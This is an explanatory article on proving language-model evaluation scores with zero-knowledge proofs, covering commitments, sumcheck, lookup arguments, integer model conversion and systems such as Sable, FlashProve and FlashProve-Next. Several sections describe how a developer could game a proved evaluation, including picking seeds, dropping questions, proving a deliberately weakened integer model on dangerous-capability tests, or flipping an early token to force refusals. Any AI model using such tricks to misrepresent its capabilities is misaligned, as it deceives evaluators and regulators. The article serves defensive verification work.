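# Proving the results of evaluations run on confidential language models

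## What it means to prove an evaluation result

An evaluation of a language model is a test in which someone gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades its answers by a stated rule and reports a score, usually the share of answers that passed. Developers publish these scores to show that a model is good at mathematics or programming, or that it is bad at harmful tasks, such as helping to make a weapon. A proof of an evaluation result is a file that accompanies the score and lets an outsider confirm, by calculation alone, that one particular model earned it, without having a copy of the model.

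Evaluation results need proof because most leading developers keep their models' weights secret. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. Without them, an outsider who doubts a score cannot run the model independently to check it, and a dishonest provider can invent the outputs or the average score, as South, Camuto and colleagues observed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Outsiders can test the model through the developer's public interface, but the developer then sees their questions and may, deliberately or by accident, train the next model on them. An evaluator also cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Giving evaluators the weights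 would solve most of these problems, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### From weights to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, as its running example. The program combines the tokens so far with the model's weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special stop token or reaches a length limit.

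The randomness in a model's answer comes from how the software picks each token. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1 after "The capital of Australia is", the software lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number, and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.45 gives Canberra and 0.73 gives Sydney. The software derives all the draws for an answer from one starting number, the seed. Anyone with the weights, the question and the seed could therefore repeat the answer exactly, provided their arithmetic matched to the last digit. A developer can also set the software to always pick the most probable token, in which case the seed has no effect.

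### Commitments, proofs and SNARKs

A provider can use cryptography to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, without revealing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this approach for ordinary chat traffic.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data so that nobody can change it later. For example, Ana might want to show on Sunday that she had predicted Saturday's football result by Friday. On Friday she writes down "2–1" followed by a long random number, runs the line through a hash function (a public procedure that turns any data into a short fingerprint) and posts the fingerprint. On Sunday she reveals the line, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. She cannot switch to "3–0", because nobody knows how to find a second line with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call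 this property binding. Her friends also cannot read the prediction early, a property called hiding. Without the random number, they could hash every plausible result until one matched. A developer can commit to a set of weights in the same way. If the weights are already public, hiding is unnecessary, and Solberg leaves it out so that anyone who downloads the model can recompute the commitment.

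The developer is the prover, who holds the weights and makes the proof. The outsider is the verifier, who checks the proof without the weights. In *NanoZK* (2026), one of several proof systems for language models, the provider first publishes its commitment. An auditor then sends a question, and the provider returns an answer with a proof. The auditor accepts the answer only if the proof checks against the commitment. The auditor learns neither the weights nor the intermediate values of the computation, but the provider can read the auditor's question.

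A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual illustration has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or leaves them, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can tell him every time whether he swapped them. After twenty correct answers, the friend has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

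The same game illustrates soundness, the property that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. If the balls were identical, the prover would have to guess, and would guess right twenty times in a row in about one game in a million. For the protocol behind Sable, Solberg calculates an error of $2^{-103}$, roughly one in $10^{31}$, before allowing for an attacker who makes many attempts. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that soundness for a test means the developer cannot substitute other weights, alter the declared architecture or scoring formula, or claim a value that the committed weights do not reach.

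A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge, so a valid proof can still leak information about a confidential model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights to the verifier. Solberg calculates that a client could recover every weight by linear algebra from about 19,000 proofs, and recommends the system, as built, only for open models. A test of 2,000 questions with ten answers each, proved one answer at a time, would exceed that number with 20,000 proofs.

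Ana's colour-blind friend has to be in the room to be convinced. A bystander who watches a recording learns nothing, since the two players could have arranged the swaps beforehand. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) removes the need for a live verifier. The prover computes the verifier's random challenges from a hash of its own earlier messages, so it has to settle those messages before it can learn the challenge. The result is a file that anyone can check later. "Succinct" means that checking takes much less work than redoing the computation. For the small language model that South and colleagues tested, making a proof took 2,781 seconds and checking it took 2.69 seconds. A SNARK that is also zero-knowledge is called a zk-SNARK.

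### The 2024 proposal

Several groups had already mentioned proving a model's accuracy as a possible use of their systems, and one had worked out how to do it for image classifiers. South and colleagues were the first to do it end to end for arbitrary models. They addressed two false claims a provider might make: that a model with a certain score exists, and that the model now serving customers is the one that earned the score. They call the second a Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker. In this scenario, a vendor tunes a model for safety, which reduces its performance somewhat, reports the safety results, and then serves the untuned version.

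The paper's procedure first translates the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic constraints that hold only if every step of the computation was correct. The developer then runs the model over the test set in the ordinary way and makes one proof for each input. Each proof ties the input and output to $H(W)$, a hash of the weights that is computed inside the circuit so that the weights stay private. The paper calls the bundle of proofs a verifiable evaluation attestation.

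The way to prove a score with the least computation is to publish every output with its proof and let readers calculate the score. Readers can then also calculate results the developer didn't report, such as a face-recognition model's accuracy for each group of people. However, they could also use the outputs to train a model that imitates the original. To avoid this, the developer can publish only the average score, with a further proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the average is correct. This takes more computation, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the average.

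The weight hash also links the evaluation to later use of the model. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same $H(W)$ yields that answer from that input. The provider produces this proof only when challenged, an approach the paper calls "predict, then prove". South and colleagues concede that the guarantee has a small gap. A successful proof shows that the provider has a model that can produce the answer, but not that this model produced it at the time. Frequent, unpredictable challenges narrow the gap.

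The largest language model in the experiments, a version of nanoGPT, had only 250,000 parameters (weights). It needed a 219-gigabyte proving key, and each proof took 2,781 seconds. Because the method requires a separate proof for every token, proving a 100-token answer would have taken about 77 hours, though several machines could share the work. South and colleagues said their system could not handle frontier models. Since then, the size of the models has changed much more than the logic of the claim. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's FlashProve prototype handled a model with 400 billion parameters two years later.

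### The full statement

For a language model that logic needs more parts than a hash and an average. Liang and colleagues have the developer prove $v = \mathcal{L}(f(S))$: the committed model $f$, run on the auditor's texts $S$, reaches the value $v$ under a scoring formula $\mathcal{L}$. By default the formula measures how much probability the model gave to text that already exists, so the model writes nothing and no seed comes in. Solberg's statement has the seed and the written answer, but it covers replies and no grades. A proved evaluation with written answers takes both. The developer publishes a commitment $C$, questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$, seeds $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and a score $s$, and proves that there exist weights $W$ such that

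$$C=\mathsf{Commit}(W),\qquad y_i=\mathsf{Gen}(W,x_i,r_i),\qquad g_i=\mathsf{Grade}(x_i,y_i)\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

$\mathsf{Gen}$ is the whole procedure that turns a question into an answer $y_i$, with its settings and its rule for stopping. $\mathsf{Grade}$ turns the answer into a grade $g_i$, with the help of an answer key if there is one. (A hiding commitment also takes a random number, which the formula omits.)

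"There exist" is too weak if read literally. A 32-byte commitment is so much shorter than billions of weights that vast numbers of different weight sets must share it, and some of those would presumably answer every question correctly. An "argument of knowledge" therefore requires the prover to know suitable weights. Since nobody can find the other weight sets that share the commitment, the prover can only know the ones it committed to.

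For example, suppose a developer first publishes the commitment $C$. An auditor then sends three questions, each with a seed, asking for 7 × 8, the capital of Australia, and the gas plants take in for photosynthesis. Each answer is graded 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. The model answers "56", "Sydney" and "carbon dioxide", so the grades are 1, 0 and 1 and the score is 2/3. The developer sends back the score with a proof. The auditor runs the verifier on the commitment, questions, seeds, key, score and proof, and the verifier accepts.

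If the developer instead announced a perfect score, it would have to prove that the second answer was "Canberra". But these weights with this seed produce "Sydney", and soundness rules out a proof of any other answer. Different weights might produce "Canberra", but they would not match $C$.

A developer can also get a perfect score in other ways while the proof remains valid. If it can choose the second seed, it can search for one that produces "Canberra". It can drop the second question and report two out of two, or write a grading rule that accepts any large Australian city. If it sees the questions before committing to a model, it can train the answers into the weights, which is why Liang and colleagues have the auditor choose the texts only after receiving the commitment. It can also commit to many models, test them all and publish the best. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that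 tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer. All 27 scores could have been true and proved. On a test of dangerous knowledge, where the developer would like a low score, it could cut an answer off before the harmful step. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the statement for this sort of reason, because otherwise any opening part of a valid answer would also count as valid.

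A committed evaluation closes some of these routes. In one, commitments fix the model, the questions, the settings and the grading rule before the run. The rest depends on premises that the formula takes for granted:

1. $W$ and $C$: the committed weights are the ones people care about. Most systems prove an integer model, a whole-number version of the original, and the served model that customers use may differ from both.
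2. $\mathsf{Gen}$: the constraints in the proof match every step from the question to the last token.
3. The equals signs: the verifier checks all of the computation. Some cheaper proofs commit to the whole and check a random part.
4. The proof itself: the system is sound in its mathematics and also in its code. The one that South and colleagues used further assumes that at least one contributor to a public ceremony destroyed a secret number.
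5. $r_i$: the developer did not pick the seeds.
6. $n$: no question, answer or entire run has gone missing.
7. $\mathsf{Grade}$: the rule measures what its name suggests. For open-ended answers the grader is often a judge, that is, another language model.
8. $x_i$, when the model uses tools: web pages, program output and other outside data are what the developer presents them as.
9. The size of $n$ again: somebody can afford to prove enough answers for the average to mean anything.
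10. $s$: the score reflects what the model can do. Weak prompts and too few attempts give a low score that is perfectly genuine.
11. The reader's side: a regulator or researcher knows which product $C$ belongs to, and has grounds for the other ten.

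## Which model the proof speaks of: integer versions and the original

A proved score applies to the weights committed to in $C$, which in most proof systems differ from the weights that training produced. Training produces a checkpoint, a file of floating-point weights, usually in BF16 format, which uses 16 bits per number and keeps between two and three significant digits. The developer then makes two models from the checkpoint: an integer model for the proof and a served model for users. The served model often has its weights reduced to 8 bits and a system prompt and filters added. The checkpoint and both models may share a product name, but they can give different answers to the same question.

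### Why floating-point inference has no single answer

A computer rounds after every floating-point operation, so the order of operations matters. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, where the same effect appears in less significant digits.

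A layer of a large model adds up thousands of products for each number it outputs, and a GPU splits each sum among many small processors. The split depends on the kernel (the GPU program for that operation), the type and number of GPUs, and how many requests the server is handling together, so one user's answer can change because other users sent requests at the same time.

Most of these differences stay in the last digits and have no effect. But when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked. The model then computes every later token from a different text. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes to the system configuration alone moved the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the software always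 picked the most probable token. For this reason, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) recommends sampling at random over several runs and publishing the mean with error bars.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the rounding is not random in itself, since a software simulation of the GPU can predict and reproduce it exactly. That helps an inspector who can rerun the model on a second machine. Solberg points out that a proof of the same computation would first have to fix the order of every addition, which current kernels do not do. Most proof systems use whole numbers instead, because the order of addition doesn't change their sum (256 + 1 + 1 is always 258).

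### Making the integer version

Sable's conversion program turns each weight into a whole number between −127 and 127 and gives each column of weights a shared scale that is a power of two. At a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 94, which stands for 0.7344. The numbers passed between layers have 24 bits, and the program rounds them to 8 bits before each matrix multiplication. Lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential. With these changes, every step has exactly one correct result.

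Even a single leftover floating-point step can make a whole-number model's output vary between runs. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) describe another proof system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs (SLP), which also uses a whole-number version of the model. They set up the same version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, ten times on a GPU and repeated a run twice each time. Four of the 20 repeats produced different tokens, and they attributed this to floating-point work that remained on the GPU.

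Sable's proof does not involve the original checkpoint, so a proof can be valid even if the integer model is useless, and a verifier could not tell from the proof. Lim and Yong's first TinyLlama conversion was nearly useless. It kept only 12 bits for the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and the model wrote disconnected fragments. Given the same preceding text, it chose the same next token as the original 16% of the time. When they widened the residual stream to about 24 bits, agreement rose to about 90%. The test was small, with 16 prompts and eight tokens each, but the difference was also plain in the generated text.

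### How closely the versions agree

The usual way to compare the two versions is to run both on the same text and count how often they rank the same next token first. All the agreement figures below come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Solberg compared 296,815 predictions per model with the BF16 original. After the repair, Lim and Yong compared 334,705 with a 32-bit run of TinyLlama, using two sets of calibration text. Solberg cites disagreement between FlashProve and the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two text sets. The last two columns give scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

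| System | Model | Same first choice | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |
| SLP | TinyLlama-1.1B | 84.8–84.9% | not reported | not reported |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 93.2% and 90.6% | not run | not run |

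The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the models and reference runs differ. FlashProve also starts from a third-party 4-bit release of the weights, so its gap presumably includes the degradation from that compression.

Ordinary 8-bit versions, which companies already serve, are a better comparison. On Qwen2.5-32B, two common kinds matched the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions. Sable's version disagrees with the original two to three times as often as these. Solberg traced about a third of its loss on this model to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to weight earlier tokens. Using 12 bits for those numbers reduces the loss by 37%, but he estimates that proofs would take 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

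### Why the scores barely move

In ordinary text, several next words are often acceptable, so a model can change its first choice at one position in seven without doing much worse on tests. The original Qwen2.5-32B ranked the word piece that Wikipedia actually used first 62.0% of the time, and the integer version did so 60.4% of the time. At most of the positions where they differed, either both were wrong or one version's correct choice was offset by the other's at another position.

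MMLU is even less sensitive to rounding, because only the ranking of the answer letters counts. Rounding changes an answer only when its error exceeds the lead of the best letter over the second. Solberg found that for Qwen2.5-32B, the best letter was typically about 4,000 times as probable as the second, and the integer version's errors shifted that ratio by a factor of six to ten. For Qwen3-32B, the typical ratio was only about 270, and errors of the same size changed more answers.

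Changes in opposite directions also cancel in the average, so two versions with equal average scores can have rather different abilities. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B solved 54 problems that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the original missed. The outcome changed on 85 of 1,319 problems, but the score fell by only 1.7 points.

The longer an answer is, the more likely the integer version and the original are to differ somewhere in it. If they agreed independently at 85% of positions, they would give identical eight-token answers 27% of the time and identical 100-token answers about once in eleven million. Independence is a crude assumption, but Lim and Yong found 31% of their eight-token continuations identical, which is close to that estimate. Different wording can lead to the same answer, but it can also change how the model approaches a problem. The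 integer Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its GSM8K answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. The integer version got 89.2% of its step-by-step answers right and 94.2% of its direct ones. Step-by-step answers are also longer, so Solberg had to raise the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens to keep the score from mostly reflecting changes of style.

Neither Solberg nor Lim and Yong tested a rare or dangerous ability. Results on Wikipedia text and school mathematics are weak evidence about one, since a model may only barely have the ability, and an average over common text would hardly reflect that. Sable's sampling rule also separates the integer version from the original, because it gives zero probability to any token less than about 1/8,000 as probable as the most probable one. If a dangerous answer depends on such a token, the original might produce it once in many thousands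 of attempts, while the integer version could never produce it using that token.

### Proving the original within a rounding radius

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, takes a different approach and does without an integer model. (The design comes from an independent researcher, not from Anthropic.) The provider commits to the weights in the format it really serves and lets the ordinary software run. A proof then has to show that each operation it checks came out right to within the rounding error that the hardware could honestly have made. It works as follows:

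1. The provider publishes a commitment to the deployed weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The commitment also covers a rounding contract, which gives the largest error that each kind of operation may make on the provider's hardware.
2. While the model answers, the software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step. Afterwards the provider commits to the record.
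3. A random draw selects some of the recorded operations. For each one, the prover recomputes the result from the recorded inputs in exact arithmetic, inside the proof.
4. The prover also works out a radius from the contract. The operation passes if the recorded output lies within that radius of the exact result.
5. For a random selection of tokens, the prover recomputes the scores of all candidates with their radii and checks that an honest run could have picked the token in the answer.

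For a sum of products, the contract has the form

$$\Bigl|\hat v-\sum_i a_i b_i\Bigr|\;\le\;\gamma\sum_i |a_i b_i|+\eta ,$$

where $\hat v$ is the recorded output and $\gamma$ depends on the number format and the depth of the chain of additions. The small constant $\eta$ covers numbers so tiny that the hardware rounds them to zero. Take $\gamma=0.00001$ and ignore $\eta$. If the products are 0.5 and 0.5, the exact sum is 1 and the radius is 0.00001. If they are 1,000 and −999, the sum is again 1, but the radius is about 0.02, because the hardware had to round much larger numbers on the way. Song proves that no fixed percentage can do this job, since some inputs would push honest errors past any such limit.

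Each check starts from the inputs the software actually used, so errors from earlier layers do not accumulate in the radius. Checking a whole layer at once would allow tens of times the true error. In Song's tests on five models, no honest operation failed its check, across 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations and 1.96 million rows of other operations. It remains an assumption that any given kernel meets its contract.

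The method also lets some dishonest work through. By default, a proof guarantees only that less than half of the computation, weighted by the work each part takes, falls outside the radius, and that less than half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Within the radius, a provider can skip attention to earlier tokens that carry very little weight. When the checks covered only attention outputs, Song found that this could save 12–15% of the work on Qwen3-4B at a context of 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Small errors chosen on purpose can also add up. Lim and Yong cite a network constructed by Zamir (2026) in which small deviations at each layer, all within tolerance, steer the final result. Song therefore does not promise that two compliant runs will give the same tokens.

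### An integer version that is weak at the dangerous task

Suppose a developer's original model gets 60% on a test of hazardous laboratory work and its integer version gets 20%. The developer commits to the integer version, runs the test and proves the 20% score. The proof is valid, and the score is correct for the committed weights. On a mathematics test, the lower score would count against the developer, but here it makes the original model look safer than it is.

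General benchmarks would probably not reveal the gap. If questions of this kind made up 1% of MMLU, or 140 of its 14,042, a fall in accuracy on them from 60% to 20% would mean 56 fewer correct answers and lower the total score by 0.4 points. The integer Qwen2.5-32B lost 1.4 points, or nearly 200 correct answers, so its loss could include three gaps of this size.

The weakness could arise by accident, if the model's dangerous knowledge depends on narrow margins that rounding upsets. A developer could also produce it on purpose, because the conversion involves choices. When Solberg changed how the two Qwen3 models divide their precision between two sets of numbers in attention, MMLU rose by 2.6 and 3.0 points without adding work to the proof. A developer could try many such settings and keep the one with the lowest score on the dangerous test. It could even retrain the weights before rounding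 them, since the proof doesn't tie them to the checkpoint.

For an open model, anyone can rerun the conversion and compare commitments. For a confidential one, the developer would also have to commit to the original checkpoint and prove that a public conversion program, with settings fixed in advance, produced the integer weights from it. That would prevent the developer from retraining the model or searching for convenient settings. The integer version could still be weaker by accident, and to find out, someone has to give both versions the dangerous-capability test and compare their answers question by question. The evaluator would need some other access to the original, because its answers would come without a proof, and would need to repeat the runs, because its score can shift with the hardware.

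The developer could instead serve the integer version, so that the low score describes the model customers get. Whether customers actually receive that version is a separate question. Serving it looks practical for Sable. Solberg's software generated 27.5 tokens a second for a single request, compared with 25.3 for a common 8-bit version, and ran at 79% of that version's speed with 32 requests at once. But the stronger original would still be on the developer's servers, where staff could use it or an intruder could steal it.

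FlashProve-Next removes the conversion and so prevents this way of lowering the score, but its thresholds allow another. A developer could change one early token in each answer so that the model starts to refuse, then let it generate the rest without interference. This changes 0.2% of the tokens in a 500-token answer, while the default threshold is 50%. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by running cheaper models, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and the altered token would still be within the threshold.

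## How a language model's computation is proved

To prove an answer, a developer commits to the model's weights and to the trace, the list of numbers that the integer model computed between the question and the answer. The developer then shows that every number in the trace follows from earlier ones by the model's rules. Solberg's Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers for Qwen2.5-32B on a text of 16,384 tokens. The verifier sees almost none of these numbers and instead checks random combinations of them. A single wrong number would almost certainly make the check fail.

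### The trace as numbers in a finite field

A model generates its answer one token at a time, but once the answer is complete, the prover can run the question and answer through the model together in one pass. This gives the scores of all candidate tokens at every position, and the proof shows that each answer token follows from the scores at the position before it. A 500-token question with a 100-token answer takes 599 positions, because the model doesn't need to process the last token.

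Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and passes 5,120 numbers per token from each layer to the next. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. Between the multiplications, the model applies other functions. Normalization rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. Attention scores how relevant each earlier token is, and softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, to each number.

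All arithmetic in the proof takes place in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$. Each result is replaced by its remainder on division by $p$. With $p=101$, 60 + 50 gives 9, and 100 acts as −1 because 100 + 1 gives 0. Division is also possible. For example, multiplying by 38 undoes multiplying by 8, because 8 × 38 = 304, which leaves a remainder of 1.

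Two different polynomials of degree $d$ over a finite field can agree at no more than $d$ points. If the field has far more than $d$ elements, comparing two polynomials at one random point will almost certainly show whether they differ. The prover therefore turns each claim about many numbers into a claim about polynomials.

### Matrix multiplication by sumcheck

A list of two numbers $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ becomes a polynomial by drawing the straight line through them, $\tilde f(r)=(1-r)f(0)+r f(1)$. For a longer list, each entry's position is written in binary as $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and the multilinear extension has one variable for each binary digit:

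$$\tilde f(r)=\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n} f(x)\prod_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(r_jx_j+(1-r_j)(1-x_j)\bigr).$$

At the original positions this gives back the list. Everywhere else it gives a blend of all the entries. If $C=AB$ is a product of matrices, the extensions satisfy

$$\tilde C(r,s)=\sum_{k}\tilde A(r,k)\,\tilde B(k,s),$$

where $r$ stands for the row, $s$ for the column, and $k$ runs over the inner index of the product. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum without adding it up. Take

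$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

1. The verifier picks a random place to test, say $r=2$ and $s=3$. Blending the rows of $C$ with weights −1 and 2 gives (67, 78). Blending those two with weights −2 and 3 gives $\tilde C(2,3)=100$.
2. The same blends turn the rows of $A$ into (5, 6) and the columns of $B$ into (8, 10), and indeed 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. The prover sends the polynomial $g(k)=(5+k)(8+2k)=40+18k+2k^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=40+60=100$.
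3. The verifier draws a random challenge, say 4, and calculates $g(4)=144$.
4. The prover states that $\tilde A(2,4)=9$ and $\tilde B(4,3)=16$. Their product is 144, as it should be. The verifier still has to confirm the 9 and the 16, which is the job of the commitments to $A$ and $B$.

Suppose the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50. Then $\tilde C(2,3)$ would be 106, and the prover would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. It might send $40+24k+2k^2$. At the challenge $k=4$, this polynomial gives 168, but the true matrices give 144, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial can match the true one at no more than two points. Sable draws these challenges from an enlarged field with about $2^{124}$ elements, so the chance that a challenge is one of those points is about one in $10^{37}$.

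Larger matrices need more rounds because each challenge removes one binary digit of $k$. A matrix product with 8,192 terms in each sum takes 13 rounds. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, and the sumcheck adds only a few million field operations to the prover's work.

In a language model, $C$ is secret as well, so the verifier cannot blend its entries to compute $\tilde C(2,3)$. That value comes instead from the next step that used $C$. The proof therefore runs backward from the published answer, turning each claim about a layer's output into claims about that layer's input and weights, until it reaches the tokens of the question.

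### Lookups for softmax, normalization and activation

Sumcheck alone cannot handle softmax or normalization, because no low-degree polynomial matches an exponential or a square root. Provers instead put the function's values in a public table and show that each input-output pair in the trace is a row of that table.

LogUp, the lookup argument that Sable uses, does this for billions of values at once. Let $a_1,\dots,a_N$ be the values in the trace, $T$ the table, and $m(v)$ the number of times that the table entry $v$ occurs among them. The prover shows that

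$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{Z-a_i}=\sum_{v\in T}\frac{m(v)}{Z-v}.$$

If the two sides agree as functions of $Z$, and $N$ is smaller than $p$, then every $a_i$ is in the table. A value outside the table would make the left side infinite at $Z=a_i$, where the right side stays finite.

With the table {0, 1, 2, 3} and the values 1, 3 and 1, the entry 1 has a count of 2 and the entry 3 has a count of 1. At $Z=5$ the left side is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 and the right side is 2/4 + 1/2, so both equal 1. If the prover replaces the 3 with a 7, which is not in the table, the left side becomes 1/4 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 0. A prover that knew $Z$ would be 5 could then pass the check by declaring every count to be zero, so it has to commit to the counts before anyone draws $Z$.

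When a table represents a function $f$, each row is a pair $(x,f(x))$, which is combined into the single value $x+\beta f(x)$ using a random number $\beta$. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. A sumcheck links each level of additions to the next. This level-by-level technique is called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

To compute softmax in Sable, the prover first states the highest attention score for each token. It subtracts each score from that maximum and looks up the exponential of the negated difference in a table whose results run from 0 to 1,024. It then adds the results, looks up the reciprocal of the total, and multiplies each result by it. If the prover stated too low a maximum, a higher score would give a negative difference, for which the exponential table has no row. It cannot state too high a maximum because it must point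 to the earlier token that produced it. Normalization uses a sum of squares and a table of inverse square roots, and the activation function has its own table.

The prover also uses a lookup table to show that a number was rounded correctly. Suppose the model divides 45 by 8 and rounds the result to $c=6$. The prover shows that $45+4-8c$ is in a table of the numbers 0 to 7. For $c=6$ the value is 1, but rounding to 5 would give 9 and rounding to 7 would give −7, neither of which is in the table.

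### Commitments to weights and activations

The sumcheck example left the verifier with two values to confirm, $\tilde A(2,4)=9$ and $\tilde B(4,3)=16$. An ordinary hash would fix the matrices, but the prover would have to reveal all of $A$ to show that the 9 is right. A polynomial commitment fixes the numbers and also lets the prover show the value of their extension at a point chosen later. Sable builds one from hashes:

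1. The prover treats the numbers as coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points. This is a Reed–Solomon code. If two lists differ in even one number, their codes differ in more than half of the positions.
2. It hashes the code in a Merkle tree, a pyramid of hashes in which each entry is the hash of the two below it. The top of the pyramid is the commitment. The prover can later reveal one position of the code with the few hashes that connect it to the top.
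3. To show a value, the prover folds the list. With the challenge 4, each pair $(a,b)$ becomes $-3a+4b$, so the entries 1, 2, 3, 4 of $A$ become 5 and 7. With the row point 2, these become −5 + 14 = 9. The same folds turn the code into shorter and shorter codes, and the prover commits to those too.
4. The verifier opens the codes at random positions, 153 of them in Sable, and checks that each folded entry matches the entries it came from.

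The 153 openings test the whole list because the code spreads every number over all the positions. A prover that changed one weight out of millions would have to hide changes in more than half of the encoded positions.

The developer encodes the weights once and reuses their commitment for every proof. The trace needs a new commitment each time because it contains the activations, the numbers that the layers compute for a particular text. The prover has to commit to them before it sees any challenge.

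### Hashes in place of the verifier's challenges

The proof is reliable only if the prover doesn't know a challenge in advance. If the prover with the false entry 51 had known the challenge would be 4, it could have sent $40+26k$. This polynomial passes both tests because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 106 and its value at 4 is 144.

A SNARK prevents this by taking each challenge from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. In the example, the hash would cover the commitments, the claimed value 106 and the polynomial. Switching to $40+26k$ would therefore produce a new challenge, and the new polynomial would almost certainly fail it. Sable's prover hashes the public statement, then the commitments to the trace and the table counts, before it obtains $Z$ and $\beta$. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it draws about 510,000 challenges this way.

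A dishonest prover can still try many versions of a message and hope for a convenient hash. Each attempt has a tiny chance of success, and Sable makes each one take more computation by adding a puzzle that requires about a billion hash calculations before the prover learns which positions to open. The verifier can check the challenges by repeating the hashing, without contacting the developer. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a library of proofs for single operations, which a prover can combine to suit different model architectures.

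### From zkLLM to DeepProve

zkLLM (2024) was the first of the dedicated systems to reach billions of parameters. In the same year South and colleagues, who compiled models into general-purpose circuits, stopped at 250,000. By Solberg's account, zkLLM uses sumcheck for the matrix operations, its own lookup argument for the rest and a special protocol for attention, and it proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference. Its commitments use elliptic curves, which make the proofs short. It works with a prime of about 255 bits, so any number in a model fits with room to spare, but every operation on such numbers is slow.

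zkGPT (2025) has a similar basis and rearranges the constraints for the non-linear functions to prove GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, regard both as incomplete: in their view zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token, and zkLLM concentrates on components such as softmax. That is a narrower reading of zkLLM than Solberg's, though neither credits it with proving a whole written answer.

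DeepProve covers every token that GPT-2 or Google's Gemma 3 generates. It combines sumcheck with lookups and certifies the finished text. Proving the generation step by step would have required either a number of constraints that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally heavy model of computer memory.

### FlashProve and hidden experts

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, follows the same overall plan for a much larger model. It replaces Llama 4 Maverick with an integer version that uses tables for the non-linear steps. FlashProve works in a 64-bit field and builds its commitments from Reed–Solomon codes and hashes. According to Anthropic, the hash-based construction should also withstand quantum computers (reported in Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

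Maverick is a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router selects the blocks of weights (the experts) that process each token. Each token uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and FlashProve's work grows with the number used. The proof has to cover the router's choice, because a developer could otherwise run a different model by using the genuine weights but sending tokens to the wrong experts. A zero-knowledge proof must also keep the choice secret, since the choice depends on the weights.

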